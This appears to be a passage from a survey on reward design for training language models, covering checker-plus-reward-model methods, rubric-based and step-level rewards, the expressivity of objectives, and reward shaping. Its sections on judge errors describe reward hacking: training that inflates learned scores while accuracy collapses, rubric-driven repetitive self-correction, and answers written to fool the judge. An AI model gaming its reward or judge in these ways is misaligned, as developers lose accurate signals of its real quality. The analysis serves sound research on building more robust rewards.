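The lowest reward for a passing answer is 1 − β, and the highest for a failing answer is α. Every passing answer is therefore sure to outscore every failing one only if α + β < 1. Tao and colleagues allow either setting to be as high as 1, but with both at 0.6, the best failing answer would get 0.6 and the worst passing answer 0.4. Their experiments use 0.05 or 0.1, so the verdict always comes first and the learned score only ranks answers with the same verdict.

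HERO also restores a training signal when all the answers get the same verdict. Suppose the two failing answers were the whole group. Their rewards are 0.1 and −0.1, and the standard deviation is 0.1, so their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if one had passed and the other had failed. Under the standard GRPO formula, α cancels out in such a group, so a small α limits the reward model's influence only in groups that contain both verdicts. When all the answers get the same verdict, the reward model's scores alone determine what the language model learns.

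If a checker wrongly rejects a correct answer but accepts another in the same group, the rejected answer can earn at most α, which is less than any accepted answer earns. If the checker rejects the whole group, a high learned score can rank the correct answer first, but it can also rank a wrong answer first, and the checker provides no protection against that.

HERO also gives more weight to prompts whose learned scores vary widely, using a multiplier between 0.4 and 3 in the experiments. Tao and colleagues write the multiplier as part of the reward, but dividing by the standard deviation would then cancel it, because it is the same for every answer to a prompt. Presumably it acts on the advantage instead, since leaving it out changed the results.

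### HERO's results

Tao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 2,000 mathematics problems with eight sampled answers each. They used three sets of problems: easy to check, hard to check, and an equal mixture. They measured accuracy on four test sets with easy-to-check answers and two with hard-to-check answers. GPT-4o, a stronger language model, compared each hard-to-check answer with the reference. Before this training, Qwen3-4B scored 48.2 on the easy-to-check tests and 47.1 on the hard-to-check ones.

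| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-verify tests | Hard-to-verify tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Reward model only | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| | Checker only | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | Reward model only | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| | Checker only | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Reward model only | 55.1 | 54.0 |
| | Checker only | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| | HERO | 58.8 | 64.1 |

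HERO had the highest average in every row. Its lead was largest on the hard tests after training on easy-to-check problems, where the checker's verdicts are reliable. After training on problems that the checker handles badly, HERO's lead on the hard tests was only 2.3 points, and the model trained with the checker alone scored slightly lower on the easy tests than it had before training. The learned score therefore helped more when added to a good checker than when compensating for a poor one.

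HERO also had the best averages with a second model, OctoThinker-8B, though its margins were smaller after training on easily checked problems. In that setting, it averaged 40.1 on the easy tests, against 38.1 for the better alternative, and 32.6 against 30.3 on the hard ones.

Another comparison suggests that mistaken verdicts explain part of the gap. When Tao and colleagues replaced the rule-based checker with a general language model that also gave only pass-or-fail verdicts, the score on the hard tests rose from 57.1 to 62.5, which is more than half of HERO's gain. On the easy tests, the change made almost no difference (58.1 against 58.3), while HERO gained 3.7 points.

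Tests of HERO's parts, with training on easily checked problems, support the rescaling. HERO scored 62.0 on the easy tests and 73.2 on one of the hard test sets, while three plain weighted sums of the verdict and the learned score reached at most 58.7 and 61.4. The checker alone scored 61.0 on that hard set, almost as high as the best sum. Removing the extra weight for prompts with varied scores lowered HERO's scores by 1.2 and 3.8 points. Using a reward model about ten times as large made little difference, giving scores of 62.8 and 71.4.

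Grading the failures mattered more than grading the successes. Tao and colleagues report that giving failing answers graded rewards, while giving every passing answer a reward of 1, raised accuracy from 59.4 to 61.4 on the easy tests and from 62.2 to 68.4 on the hard ones. An agent that is still learning seems to benefit more from knowing which of its failures came closest than from knowing which of its successes was best.

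### Rubrics as lists of pass-or-fail criteria

Many prompts have no single correct answer to compare with. For a medical question, a developer can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use such lists for training. A language model acting as a judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

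*r* = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ,

where *c*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 otherwise, and *w*ⱼ is the criterion's weight. A checker is the special case with one criterion. Each part of the specification remains Boolean, and the weights supply the grades, as in the vacuum cleaner's formula.

Gunjal and colleagues label criteria as essential, important, optional or pitfall, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They phrase pitfalls positively, so an answer earns the weight by avoiding the fault. An invented rubric for a question about chest pain might have one essential criterion (the answer tells the patient to seek emergency care), two important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total weight of 3.6. An answer that meets everything except the essential criterion scores 2.6/3.6, or 0.72. An answer that gives the emergency advice but misses one important criterion and the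 optional one gets the same score, though few doctors would consider the two answers equally good.

Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating from 1 to 10. This method did best overall in their experiments with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Compared with a judge that rated answers without a rubric, it brought relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The science result is useful because that test doesn't resemble the training reward. The researchers found fixed weights easier to interpret but hard to tune. An overall rating still involves trade-offs, but the judge makes them separately for each answer and the rating doesn't show what they were.

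A further experiment shows where the benefit comes from. It trained the model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Information given to the judge | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 23.9% |
| Answer and a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a language model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a language model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
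| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone produced roughly two thirds of the total improvement, and a rubric written without one did about equally well. Combining the two worked best, so breaking quality into criteria helps but doesn't replace knowing what a good answer contains. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

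### Rule checks, gates and vetoes

A rubric can contain criteria that a program can check, such as a number read from a chart. Yu and colleagues, at Huawei, separate these from the rest in a method called RLR³, which trains models that answer questions about images. For a checkable criterion, a language model extracts the value from the answer, and a program compares it with the target. The extracting model isn't given the target, so it can't copy it. For other criteria, a language model scores the answer 0, 0.5 or 1 against a written reference. A program could check about 61% of the criteria in the training data.

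RLR³ also stops minor merits from making up for serious failures. Each criterion is either essential or additional. An answer that fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two or more essential criteria, gets a reward of 0. Any other answer gets the weighted sum. The chest-pain answer without the emergency advice would therefore score 0 instead of 0.72.

However, the gate brings back the original difficulty. If every sampled answer scores 0 on an essential criterion, all the rewards are 0 and the prompt provides no training signal. Yu and colleagues reduce this problem by stretching each criterion's scores within the group before they apply the gate. When all the answers fall short but some come closer than others, the closest gets 0.5, which counts as partial satisfaction and can pass the gate. An answer that would fail in a strong group may therefore earn credit in a weak one.

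Yu and colleagues compared RLR³ with checker-only training on three sets of problems, using a model with 30 billion parameters that averaged 73.5 across 15 benchmarks before training:

| Training set | Checker only | RLR³ |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

These gains are consistent but modest, and scores on some benchmarks fell, in one case from 80.0 to 76.4. For both methods, Yu and colleagues reported scores from the training checkpoint with the best benchmark average, which probably inflates all the scores somewhat.

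In *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), half of the reward depends on the final answer, and the other half is the weighted share of the rubric's positive criteria that the answer meets. An answer that commits a listed pitfall, such as describing an object that isn't in the image, loses both halves, even if its result is right and it meets every positive criterion. This veto suits faults that no other merit should excuse, but it gives every listed pitfall the same effect, so the reward depends heavily on who writes the list.

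In the experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on final answers alone averaged 66.25 on four tests of general and academic knowledge. With the rubric added, the average was 67.74, and a version that also assigned credit to parts of the answer reached 68.04. On seven tests of visual mathematics, charts and logic, the full version scored 62.45, compared with 61.94 for answer-only training. The comparison doesn't isolate the veto, and the rubric and answer-only runs used different batch sizes, so these small differences are weak evidence about the effect of any single part of the design.

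### Credit for parts of an answer

Standard GRPO applies one advantage to the whole answer, so correct steps in a failed solution become less likely along with the error. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimated how often steps are wrongly rewarded or penalised by having a language model judge every step of 1,000 mathematical solutions. In solutions with a correct final answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong but would be rewarded. In solutions with an incorrect answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct but would be penalised. Half of the solutions that reached the right answer contained at least one wrong step.

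Tian and colleagues assign credit by finding the sentence that supports each verdict. They compute a separate advantage for each positive criterion and apply it only to the text up to that sentence. A criterion that every answer meets or every answer misses contributes nothing, but the others still do, so the missing-signal problem affects single criteria instead of whole prompts. They locate the sentence by approximate text matching, and when that fails, they apply the advantage to the whole answer.

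Xie and colleagues divide solutions into numbered steps and have a judge assign each rubric item to a step. Items that recommend a line of reasoning share a total reward of 0.8, items that credit an unusually good idea share 1.0, and pitfalls share a penalty of 1.0. The method adds up the rewards for each step, compares the total with those for the same step number in other solutions, and applies the result to that step's text only. The full advantage is

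outcome advantage from the checker + rubric advantage of the step.

One weakness is that the second steps of two solutions may do quite different work, so their scores aren't always comparable.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, this method averaged 72.53 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 68.96 for the method of Gunjal and colleagues and 67.26 for a strong checker-only method. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the scores were 75.81, 73.06 and 72.31, respectively. The improvement over whole-answer rubrics was largest on benchmarks with longer solutions, as one would expect if step-level credit caused it. Training without the normalisation that compares step totals between solutions reached only 56.76.

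Xie and colleagues also report that the share of solutions with a correct answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%. This result is only suggestive because it comes from 30 problems, with 14 such solutions instead of 10.

### Who sets the weights

Researchers and language models both shape the trade-offs in these rewards. Gunjal and colleagues chose the numbers for their four labels, but a language model chose the label for each criterion. In V-Rubrics, Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote the criteria and gave them numerical weights. The 50,248 training examples in V-Rubrics contain 352,938 criteria, too many for anyone to review individually. The defence that a designer's numbers are open to inspection holds for a formula with two weights but is much less convincing at this scale.

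Weights can also change for reasons unrelated to importance. In the chest-pain rubric, each important criterion accounts for 0.7/3.6, or 19%, of the reward. If the language model wrote one of them as two criteria, each with a weight of 0.7, the same content would account for 1.4/4.3, or 33%. Xie and colleagues avoid this by fixing a total for each type of item, but then each item is worth less in a longer list. A solution with four recommended lines of reasoning earns 0.2 for each, and one with two earns 0.4 for each.

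Xie and colleagues had a language model review 51,583 rubric items for whether they were correct, relevant and properly labelled, but not for whether each deserved its share of the reward. The model judged 98% of the items valid, and two of the researchers agreed with it 92% of the time on a sample of 100.

HERO doesn't need a list of weights because the checker's verdict always takes priority. The reward model ranks responses that receive the same verdict, and the basis for its scores is harder to inspect than a rubric.

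### How judge errors become incentives

A judge's occasional mistakes add noise to an evaluation. In training, as Yu and colleagues stress, a systematic mistake becomes an incentive, because the model produces more of whatever is rewarded. GRPO amplifies this effect on difficult prompts. If eight answers are all wrong and the judge accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible for a group of that size, while the other seven get −0.38 each. If one of the eight is right and the judge rejects them all, the model learns nothing from the prompt. Wrongly accepting an answer is therefore worse than wrongly rejecting one on prompts that the model almost never solves.

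Tao and colleagues observed an extreme case when they trained a model on the reward model's scores alone. On problems that the checker could not verify, the average learned score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 training steps. Accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and to almost zero by step 150. On problems that the checker could verify, accuracy rose to about 80% and stayed there. (The reward-model-only run on hard-to-verify problems in the earlier comparison scored 79.6% on the same test, so that figure must come from a checkpoint or run without the collapse.)

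The evidence on repetitive solutions is less clear. Xie and colleagues argue that whole-answer rubrics encourage a model to keep rechecking its work, because visible effort earns credit. By their measure, 48.1% of solutions looped after training with such rubrics, against 26.5% with step-level credit. But 56.8% already looped before either kind of training, so whole-answer rubrics did not create the problem. The average number of self-correcting phrases per solution is better evidence for their explanation. It rose from 0.9 to 25.4 with whole-answer rubrics and to 14.8 with step-level credit.

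They also claim that no solution can inflate its overall advantage by gaming the rubric, because the checker's part and the rubric's part are computed separately. The separation keeps errors in the rubric score from distorting the comparison of final answers, but gaming the rubric can still raise a solution's advantage because the rubric's part adds to the total. When all the final answers are wrong, only the rubric's part differs between well-formatted solutions.

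Restricting what the judge sees gives some protection. Yu and colleagues tested their scoring model on 1,000 deliberately faulty answers, 250 of each type, and measured how often it gave credit that the answer didn't deserve:

| Setting | No final answer | Irrelevant | Plausible but wrong | Written to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLR³ | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| No comparison by program | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
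| Judge also sees the image | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Targets visible as well | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |

A judge that is given the image can infer the answer from it and credit a response that never stated that answer. Tian and colleagues withhold the image from their judge, but they acknowledge that it then can't detect when a criterion misdescribes the image, so the error affects the reward.

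Even the standard version gave undeserved credit in 18% of the adversarial cases. On ordinary answers, accuracy was between 94.6% and 95.3% in all four settings, and the version without comparison by program scored highest. A developer who tested the judge only on ordinary answers would have had no reason to keep the comparison by program, even though it made the judge harder to fool.

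## Which preferences over policies each kind of objective can express

In an uncertain environment, choosing a policy means choosing a lottery over traces, such as a 90% chance of trace A and a 10% chance of trace C. The usual way to rank lotteries is to give each trace a number, called its utility, and compare the lotteries' average utilities. Some of the objectives described above rank policies this way, but others express preferences that no utility over traces can reproduce.

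### Two levels of utility

A Boolean specification is an expected-utility objective with only two levels. If every acceptable trace has utility *u*₁ and every other trace has a lower utility *u*₀, a policy's expected utility is

*u*₀ + (*u*₁ − *u*₀) × P(φ).

A Boolean specification can rank many policies, but only by their satisfaction probability, which is the total probability they put on acceptable traces. This holds whatever two numbers are assigned to acceptable and unacceptable traces.

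Suppose the hospital assigns utilities of 1 to run B, 0.8 to A, 0.6 to C and 0 to D. It then prefers a robot that always produces C (expected utility 0.6) to one that produces B or D with equal probability (expected utility 0.5). The Boolean specification reverses this preference, because the first robot satisfies it with probability 0 and the second with probability 0.5.

When nothing is random, a policy either satisfies a formula or doesn't, so a formula can sort policies into only two ranks. Subramani and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, where each of three policies repeats a different action forever. No formula can rank the three strictly, because the second policy would have to score 0 to rank below the first and 1 to rank above the third. Per-step rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for the three actions do rank them strictly.

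### Moving the grades into a random threshold

Defenders of Boolean specifications have a strong reply. Draw a threshold θ at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and require that the run's utility be at least θ. A run with utility 0.8 passes with probability 0.8. For any utility *u* between 0 and 1,

E[*u*(ξ)] = P(*u*(ξ) ≥ θ),

so the expected utility of a policy equals its probability of satisfying this specification. The idea comes from decision theory. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, read the expected utility of a lottery as the probability that it outperforms another, independent lottery. Here, the threshold is the other lottery.

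For the four hospital runs, drawing a threshold amounts to drawing one of three ordinary specifications:

| Threshold | Probability of the draw | Runs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.8 | 0.2 | B |
| above 0.6 and up to 0.8 | 0.2 | A, B |
| up to 0.6 | 0.6 | A, B, C |

B passes with probability 1, A with 0.8, C with 0.6 and D with 0. A Boolean objective can therefore express everything that an expected utility can. But the probabilities in the table set the gaps between the grades, so someone still has to supply them. The earlier example, which turned a preference for speed into a race against an invented hazard, was a special case in which the hazard rate determined the grades.

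The robot must not know the threshold before it acts. If it learned that θ was 0.5, it would have no reason to prefer run B to run C. In *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006) treat ranking options by their chance of beating a random benchmark as a general method, and point out that it reduces to expected utility when the benchmark is independent of the option being judged.

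Without independence, the method can distinguish policies that produce the same lottery over runs. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 in emergencies, which occur on half of all days, and 0.5 on other days. A robot that produces run A in emergencies and run C otherwise always passes. A robot that does the opposite passes only half the time, although both robots produce each run on half of all days. A utility over traces could make the same distinction if each trace recorded whether there was an emergency.

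Random thresholds also weaken the argument that Boolean specifications combine by fixed rules. Suppose a run has a utility of 0.8 on clearance and 0.6 on punctuality, and must pass a random threshold on each. Its chance of passing both depends on how the two thresholds are related:

- With one threshold for both goals, the chance is the smaller utility, 0.6.
- With two independent thresholds, it is the product, 0.48.
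- With thresholds θ and 1 − θ, it is 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4.

These are the three versions of "and" for graded logics that Tabuada and Neider raised in their objection. The designer still has to choose among them, but now does so by deciding how to draw the thresholds.

### Preferring a mixture to both of its parts

Suppose two wards need blood and the robot can serve only one. Sending it to the first ward gives the wards delivery probabilities of (1, 0), and sending it to the second gives (0, 1). Choosing the ward by a fair coin toss gives (0.5, 0.5). A hospital that wants to maximise the lower of the two probabilities prefers the coin toss, because it raises that probability from 0 to 0.5.

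No utility over traces can express this preference. If the two fixed policies have expected utilities *U*₁ and *U*₂, the coin toss has expected utility (*U*₁ + *U*₂)/2, which can't exceed the larger of *U*₁ and *U*₂. A random threshold doesn't help, because the resulting probability is itself an expected utility.

Taking the minimum within each trace doesn't help either, because one ward gets nothing in every trace, so the minimum is always 0 and all three policies tie. The hospital's preference depends on each ward's chance of receiving the delivery, which a trace of a single delivery does not contain.

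Making each trace cover more time can remove the difficulty. Suppose a trace is a 30-day month with one delivery a day, and its utility is the share of days on which the ward served less often got blood. Always serving the same ward then scores 0, a daily coin toss averages about 0.43, and strict alternation scores 0.5. This works when the hospital cares about the wards' shares over the month. If it cares about equal chances in a one-off delivery, a longer trace does not help.

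### Which objectives fit a utility over traces

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a ranking of lotteries fits some expected utility exactly when it satisfies four axioms. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply these axioms to agents that act over time:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
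- Transitivity: if *X* is at least as good as *Y*, and *Y* as *Z*, then *X* is at least as good as *Z*.
- Independence: mixing *X* and *Y* with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if *Y* ranks between *X* and *Z*, some mixture of *X* and *Z* is exactly as good as *Y*.

Preferring the coin toss to either fixed policy violates independence. The two fixed policies tie, so under independence, replacing one with the other in half of a mixture should make no difference. But here the replacement turns a certain delivery to one ward into a fair chance for both.

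A floor on the satisfaction probability also violates independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with a small abstract example. The same happens with the hospital's careful policy (satisfaction probability 0.99, reward 10) and its reckless one (0.60, reward 30). A floor of 0.95 rules out the reckless policy, so the careful one ranks higher. Suppose a third policy always satisfies the specification and earns 8, and the robot follows it on nine days out of ten. Using the reckless policy on the tenth day gives a satisfaction probability of 0.96 and an average reward of 10.2. Using the careful policy on that day gives 0.999 and 8.2. Both mixtures meet the floor, so the one with the reckless policy ranks higher because its average reward is greater.

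This reversal is a reason to doubt that a floor matches what the hospital wants. If the reckless policy is too dangerous to use, good behaviour on other days shouldn't make it attractive. A floor makes more sense when the hospital can handle only a fixed number of failures, for example because it has a limited number of staff to deal with them.

The objectives in earlier sections fare as follows:

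| Objective | Fits a utility over traces? | Axiom it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction probability | yes | none |
| Expected robustness value or expected grade | yes | none |
| Expected reward minus a penalty for each violation | yes | none |
| Worst grade among all possible behaviours | no | independence, continuity |
| Strict priority among several probabilities or averages | no | continuity |
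| Priorities that leave some policies unranked | no | completeness |
| Highest reward above a floor on satisfaction | no | independence, continuity |

Strict priority breaks continuity because even the smallest chance of violating the higher-priority rule outweighs any gain on a lower one. If clearance comes first, a robot certain to arrive an hour late ranks above a punctual one with a one-in-a-billion chance of a near collision.

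### A comparison of 17 kinds of objective

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways to specify objectives, which gives 289 ordered pairs. One kind of objective can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They find that five of the kinds each express a ranking that none of the other four can. The last column gives an example of what each one misses:

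| Objective | Score of a policy | A ranking it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Linear temporal logic | satisfaction probability | three policies in strict order when nothing is random |
| Reward machine | expected discounted reward, where the reward may depend on a finite memory | never entering a trap, with all nonzero risks per step counted as equally bad |
| Limit average reward | average reward per step over unlimited time | a preference about how a run begins |
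| Regularised reward | expected discounted reward, adjusted for how the policy spreads its choices over actions | using a different corridor on the way out and on the way back |
| Function of the expected reward | any function of the expected discounted reward | some rankings by limit average reward |

As the trap example shows, two utility levels can sometimes express more than a detailed reward. The probability of satisfying "never enter the trap" drops from 1 to 0 as soon as each step carries any risk. A discounted reward can't produce such a jump, even with a finite memory. Like the difficulty of learning such tasks, this difference arises only when time is unlimited.

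Suppose a robot shuttles between a pharmacy and a ward and can take the left or the right corridor each way. The hospital wants it to travel in a loop, in either direction. A reward that depends only on the robot's position and the corridor it takes next cannot express this preference. If the robot goes out by the left corridor, returning by the right must earn more than returning by the left. If it goes out by the right, returning by the left must earn more, but the reward for each return cannot depend on how the robot went out. A formula can express the preference by requiring the robot to alternate corridors, and a reward machine can do so by remembering the last corridor.

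A function of the expected reward can express a pass-or-fail requirement on policies instead of traces. Suppose the hospital accepts any policy that satisfies the specification at least 95% of the time and gives no credit for doing better. Policies with satisfaction probabilities of 1.00 and 0.95 then tie, and one with 0.90 ranks lower. If the 0.95 policy is an even mixture of the other two, its expected utility is their average, so it can tie with the best policy only if all three tie. No utility over traces can therefore express this threshold.

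Except for such functions and regularised rewards, every objective in the table is a special case of a utility over traces. Regularised rewards are an exception because they can favour choosing at random among actions that are otherwise equally good.

These results assume that environments have finitely many states and actions, that the discount factor is constant, and that policies choose actions using only the current state, whereas some tasks call for choices that depend on history. Subramani and colleagues note that their impossibility results still hold if policies may use the full history, but some of the positive results don't. They also require complete rankings, which excludes priorities that leave policies incomparable. They treat signal temporal logic as equivalent to linear temporal logic in discrete environments, so their comparison covers the verdicts of signal temporal logic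 but not its robustness values as a separate kind of objective.

### What step-by-step rewards leave out

The discounted sum of a Markovian reward, the usual objective in reinforcement learning, can express fewer preferences over policies than a utility over traces can. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines three classes of tasks that this objective mostly cannot express.

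Multi-objective tasks start with several rewards and rank policies by some rule that combines their expected totals. A single Markovian reward can produce the same ranking only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. For the hospital, any such reward that combines clearance with punctuality must fix how much of one is worth a given amount of the other. Except in degenerate cases, a single Markovian reward cannot reproduce rankings based on maximising the lowest total, applying strict priorities, counting how many thresholds a policy reaches, or maximising one total while keeping another above a minimum. For example, it can reproduce the ranking by lowest total if the same reward has the lowest total under every policy.

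In a risk-sensitive task, a reliable result is better than a gamble with a slightly higher average. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent can get a total reward of 5 for certain, or 11 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but taking the square root of each total reverses the preference, because √5 is about 2.24 and half of √11 is about 1.66. The square root is an ordinary utility over traces, but in general no Markovian reward adds up to it. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markovian rewards with a discount factor of at least 0.5 put all traces in the same order, one total must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A designer therefore can't make the agent more cautious by switching to another such reward that keeps the same order.

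Their proof considers every sequence of states and actions, including those that are impossible in the environment. In an environment shaped like a tree, where the agent never returns to a state and all reward stops at the end of a branch, a designer can transform the totals freely. But the designer must know the environment in detail, and the new reward may not have the same effect in other environments.

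Modal tasks concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. For example, an office robot might be required to always be able to return to its dock. For any one environment, some Markovian reward ranks policies correctly, for instance by penalising every state from which the robot can't reach the dock. No fixed reward works in every environment, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. Linear temporal logic doesn't capture such requirements either, because its formulas describe only what happens along a trace.

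All three results require the reward to reproduce the full ranking of policies. Making one chosen policy optimal is easy, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge. If the policy always takes the same action in a given state, the designer can give a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for any other. They consider this standard too weak because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. This is a good reason to want a correct ranking near the policies that training is likely to produce, but it gives much less reason to care how the reward orders two useless policies.

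### When a scalar reward is enough

The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton proposed in 2004, holds that every goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. Bowling and colleagues looked for the exact conditions under which it is true. Under the four axioms above, some utility over histories always exists, and a designer can define the reward for each step as the change in utility that the step causes. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened before.

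They therefore add a fifth axiom. If the same step *t* comes before two possible continuations, it may shrink the preference between them by a factor γ(*t*), but that factor must depend only on *t*. Given the other four axioms, this one holds exactly when the utility has the form

*u*(*t* followed by *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*),

where *h* is the continuation, *r*(*t*) is the reward for the step, and γ(*t*) lies between 0 and 1.

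The rule that a wet robot must dry itself before charging satisfies the first four axioms but fails the fifth if the robot observes only its position. From a dry start, the robot may equally well go straight to the charger or pass over the drying tile first. After a step in water, only the route over the drying tile is acceptable. The added step turns indifference into a preference, which no factor γ(*t*) can do. Recording in the state whether the robot is wet solves the problem, as remembering the last corridor did for the loop.

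The discount in this theorem can vary from step to step, whereas most of the impossibility results use a constant discount. For "eventually reach the goal", a designer can give no reward and set the discount to 1 until the run reaches the goal, then give a reward of 1 and set the discount to 0 from then on. The total is 1 for a run that reaches the goal, however long it takes, and 0 for any other. A constant discount below 1 would favour earlier arrival.

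Abel and colleagues had already found tasks that no Markovian reward can express. Bowling and colleagues trace these counterexamples to two sources. Some resemble the corridor loop, where the value of an action depends on what the agent does elsewhere, and these break the fifth axiom. Others concern states the agent never reaches. For example, a designer might accept a policy only if it would choose correctly in a room it never enters. This breaks the theorem's assumption that two policies are equally good if they produce the same histories.

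Some tasks can't be expressed with a Markovian reward. Abel and colleagues provide efficient algorithms that decide whether a given task can be and, if so, construct a reward that expresses it. The algorithms require a finite environment that the designer knows precisely, a condition that a simulator is more likely to meet than a hospital.

The theorem does not settle whether preferences ought to satisfy the axioms. Subramani and colleagues remark that if preferences should satisfy independence and continuity, there may be little to gain from objectives more expressive than a utility over traces. For the floor of 0.95, the axioms seem a useful warning, since the floor lets the agent be reckless on some days if it is safe enough on others. For the two wards, it is harder to call the hospital's preference for a coin toss a mistake. Whether a scalar objective is enough therefore depends partly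 on whether the designer cares about how the agent distributes chances as well as about the outcomes.

### Expressing an objective and learning it

An objective can express exactly the right ranking and still be hard to use. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive kinds is tractable to optimise in general, and they leave the trade-off between expressivity and tractability for future work. Some of their equivalence proofs also use resources that no designer has. One encodes a whole trace as a single real number, which requires unlimited precision. Another may need a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, or 40,000 reward functions for the charging robot with 100 states and four moves.

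Temporal logic can express "never enter the trap" exactly, but no algorithm can guarantee to learn the task efficiently in every environment. Conversely, a task that no Markovian reward expresses may still be learnable. Skalse and Abate cite existing algorithms for objectives with strict priorities or minimum levels, and they suggest that gradient methods could optimise any smooth function of several expected rewards.

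Two objectives with identical rankings can also differ in how much information a learner gets from each run. Under the random threshold, run A passes with probability 0.8 and run C with probability 0.6. A learner that sees only the verdicts needs about 40 runs of each for the expected difference in pass rates to be twice its standard error, while one that sees the utilities can tell them apart after one run of each.

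Expressivity also doesn't measure how hard an objective is to write down. A designer can reward a chosen policy at every step only if they already know which policy they want. They can tell a robot in one sentence to avoid states from which it can't return to its dock, but penalising those states requires a list of them. Learning the reward from people avoids some of this work, but most methods fit a Markovian reward. Both Subramani and colleagues and Skalse and Abate point out that using these methods means assuming that a Markovian reward can express people's preferences.

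## Whether graded feedback trains better agents than pass-or-fail feedback

Graded feedback can distinguish two runs sooner than pass-or-fail feedback can, but whether it trains better agents depends largely on how the designer uses the grade. The designer can keep passing as the goal and use the grade only as a hint to show the learner which failures came closest. If the grade itself is the goal, training will give up passes whenever that raises the average grade.

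### Programs that pass most of their tests

Suppose a coding agent must write a program that passes ten tests, and it has two strategies. The risky strategy passes all ten tests half the time and none otherwise. The steady strategy always passes eight. Their average rewards depend on how the designer scores a program:

| Reward for one program | Risky strategy | Steady strategy |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0.5 | 0 |
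| Fraction of tests passed | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Square of the fraction | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| All-or-nothing plus the fraction | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Rewarding the fraction of tests passed trains the agent to write programs that never pass all ten. This can be acceptable if each test checks a feature that users value separately, because eight certain features may be better than an even chance of ten. But if the program calculates drug doses, a version that gets two cases in ten wrong is useless. The risky strategy is also much better if the agent can run the tests itself and try again, because it then needs only two attempts on average to pass them all.

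*RefineRL* (2026) proposes a squared reward for competitive programming, so that passing the later tests counts for more. Squaring would not reverse the ranking here, which would take an exponent above about 3.1. The paper's reward also counts only the tests passed before the first failure, so it depends on the order of the tests. A program that fails only the last of ten tests scores 0.81, while one that fails only the first scores 0.

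When the fraction is added to the all-or-nothing reward, the risky strategy still scores higher as long as the fraction's weight is below about 1.67. If the weight is small, the fraction mostly affects the choice between strategies that pass about equally often.

### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add hints without changing which policy is best. The designer picks a potential Φ, a number for each state that says how promising it is. Each step from state *s* to state *s*′ then earns an extra reward of

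γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the agent's discount factor. Over a run of *N* steps, the discounted extra rewards cancel in pairs and leave

γ^*N* Φ(*s_N*) − Φ(*s*₀).

If the potential of every final state is 0, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. The agent can't influence the starting state, so the hints shift every policy's value by the same amount and preserve the whole ranking of policies.

Suppose the coding agent edits its program step by step, the potential is the fraction of the ten tests that the current version passes, and γ is 1. An agent that goes from passing no tests to passing five and then eight earns hints of 0.5 and 0.3. When it stops, the potential drops to 0 and it loses 0.8, so its total reward is 0. An agent that passes all ten also loses its hints when it stops, but it keeps the reward of 1 for passing. Both agents get feedback on their progress as they work, but partial progress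 adds nothing to their total reward.

The guarantee holds only if the hints use the same discount factor as the agent, the potential depends only on the state (including any memory stored in it), and the potential is 0 at the end of a run. Without the last condition, the agent keeps its final 0.8 and the hint becomes part of the goal. Ng and colleagues also proved that any hint on single steps that doesn't have this form changes the best policy in some environment. They mention an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles because it earned a reward for riding towards its destination but lost nothing for riding away.

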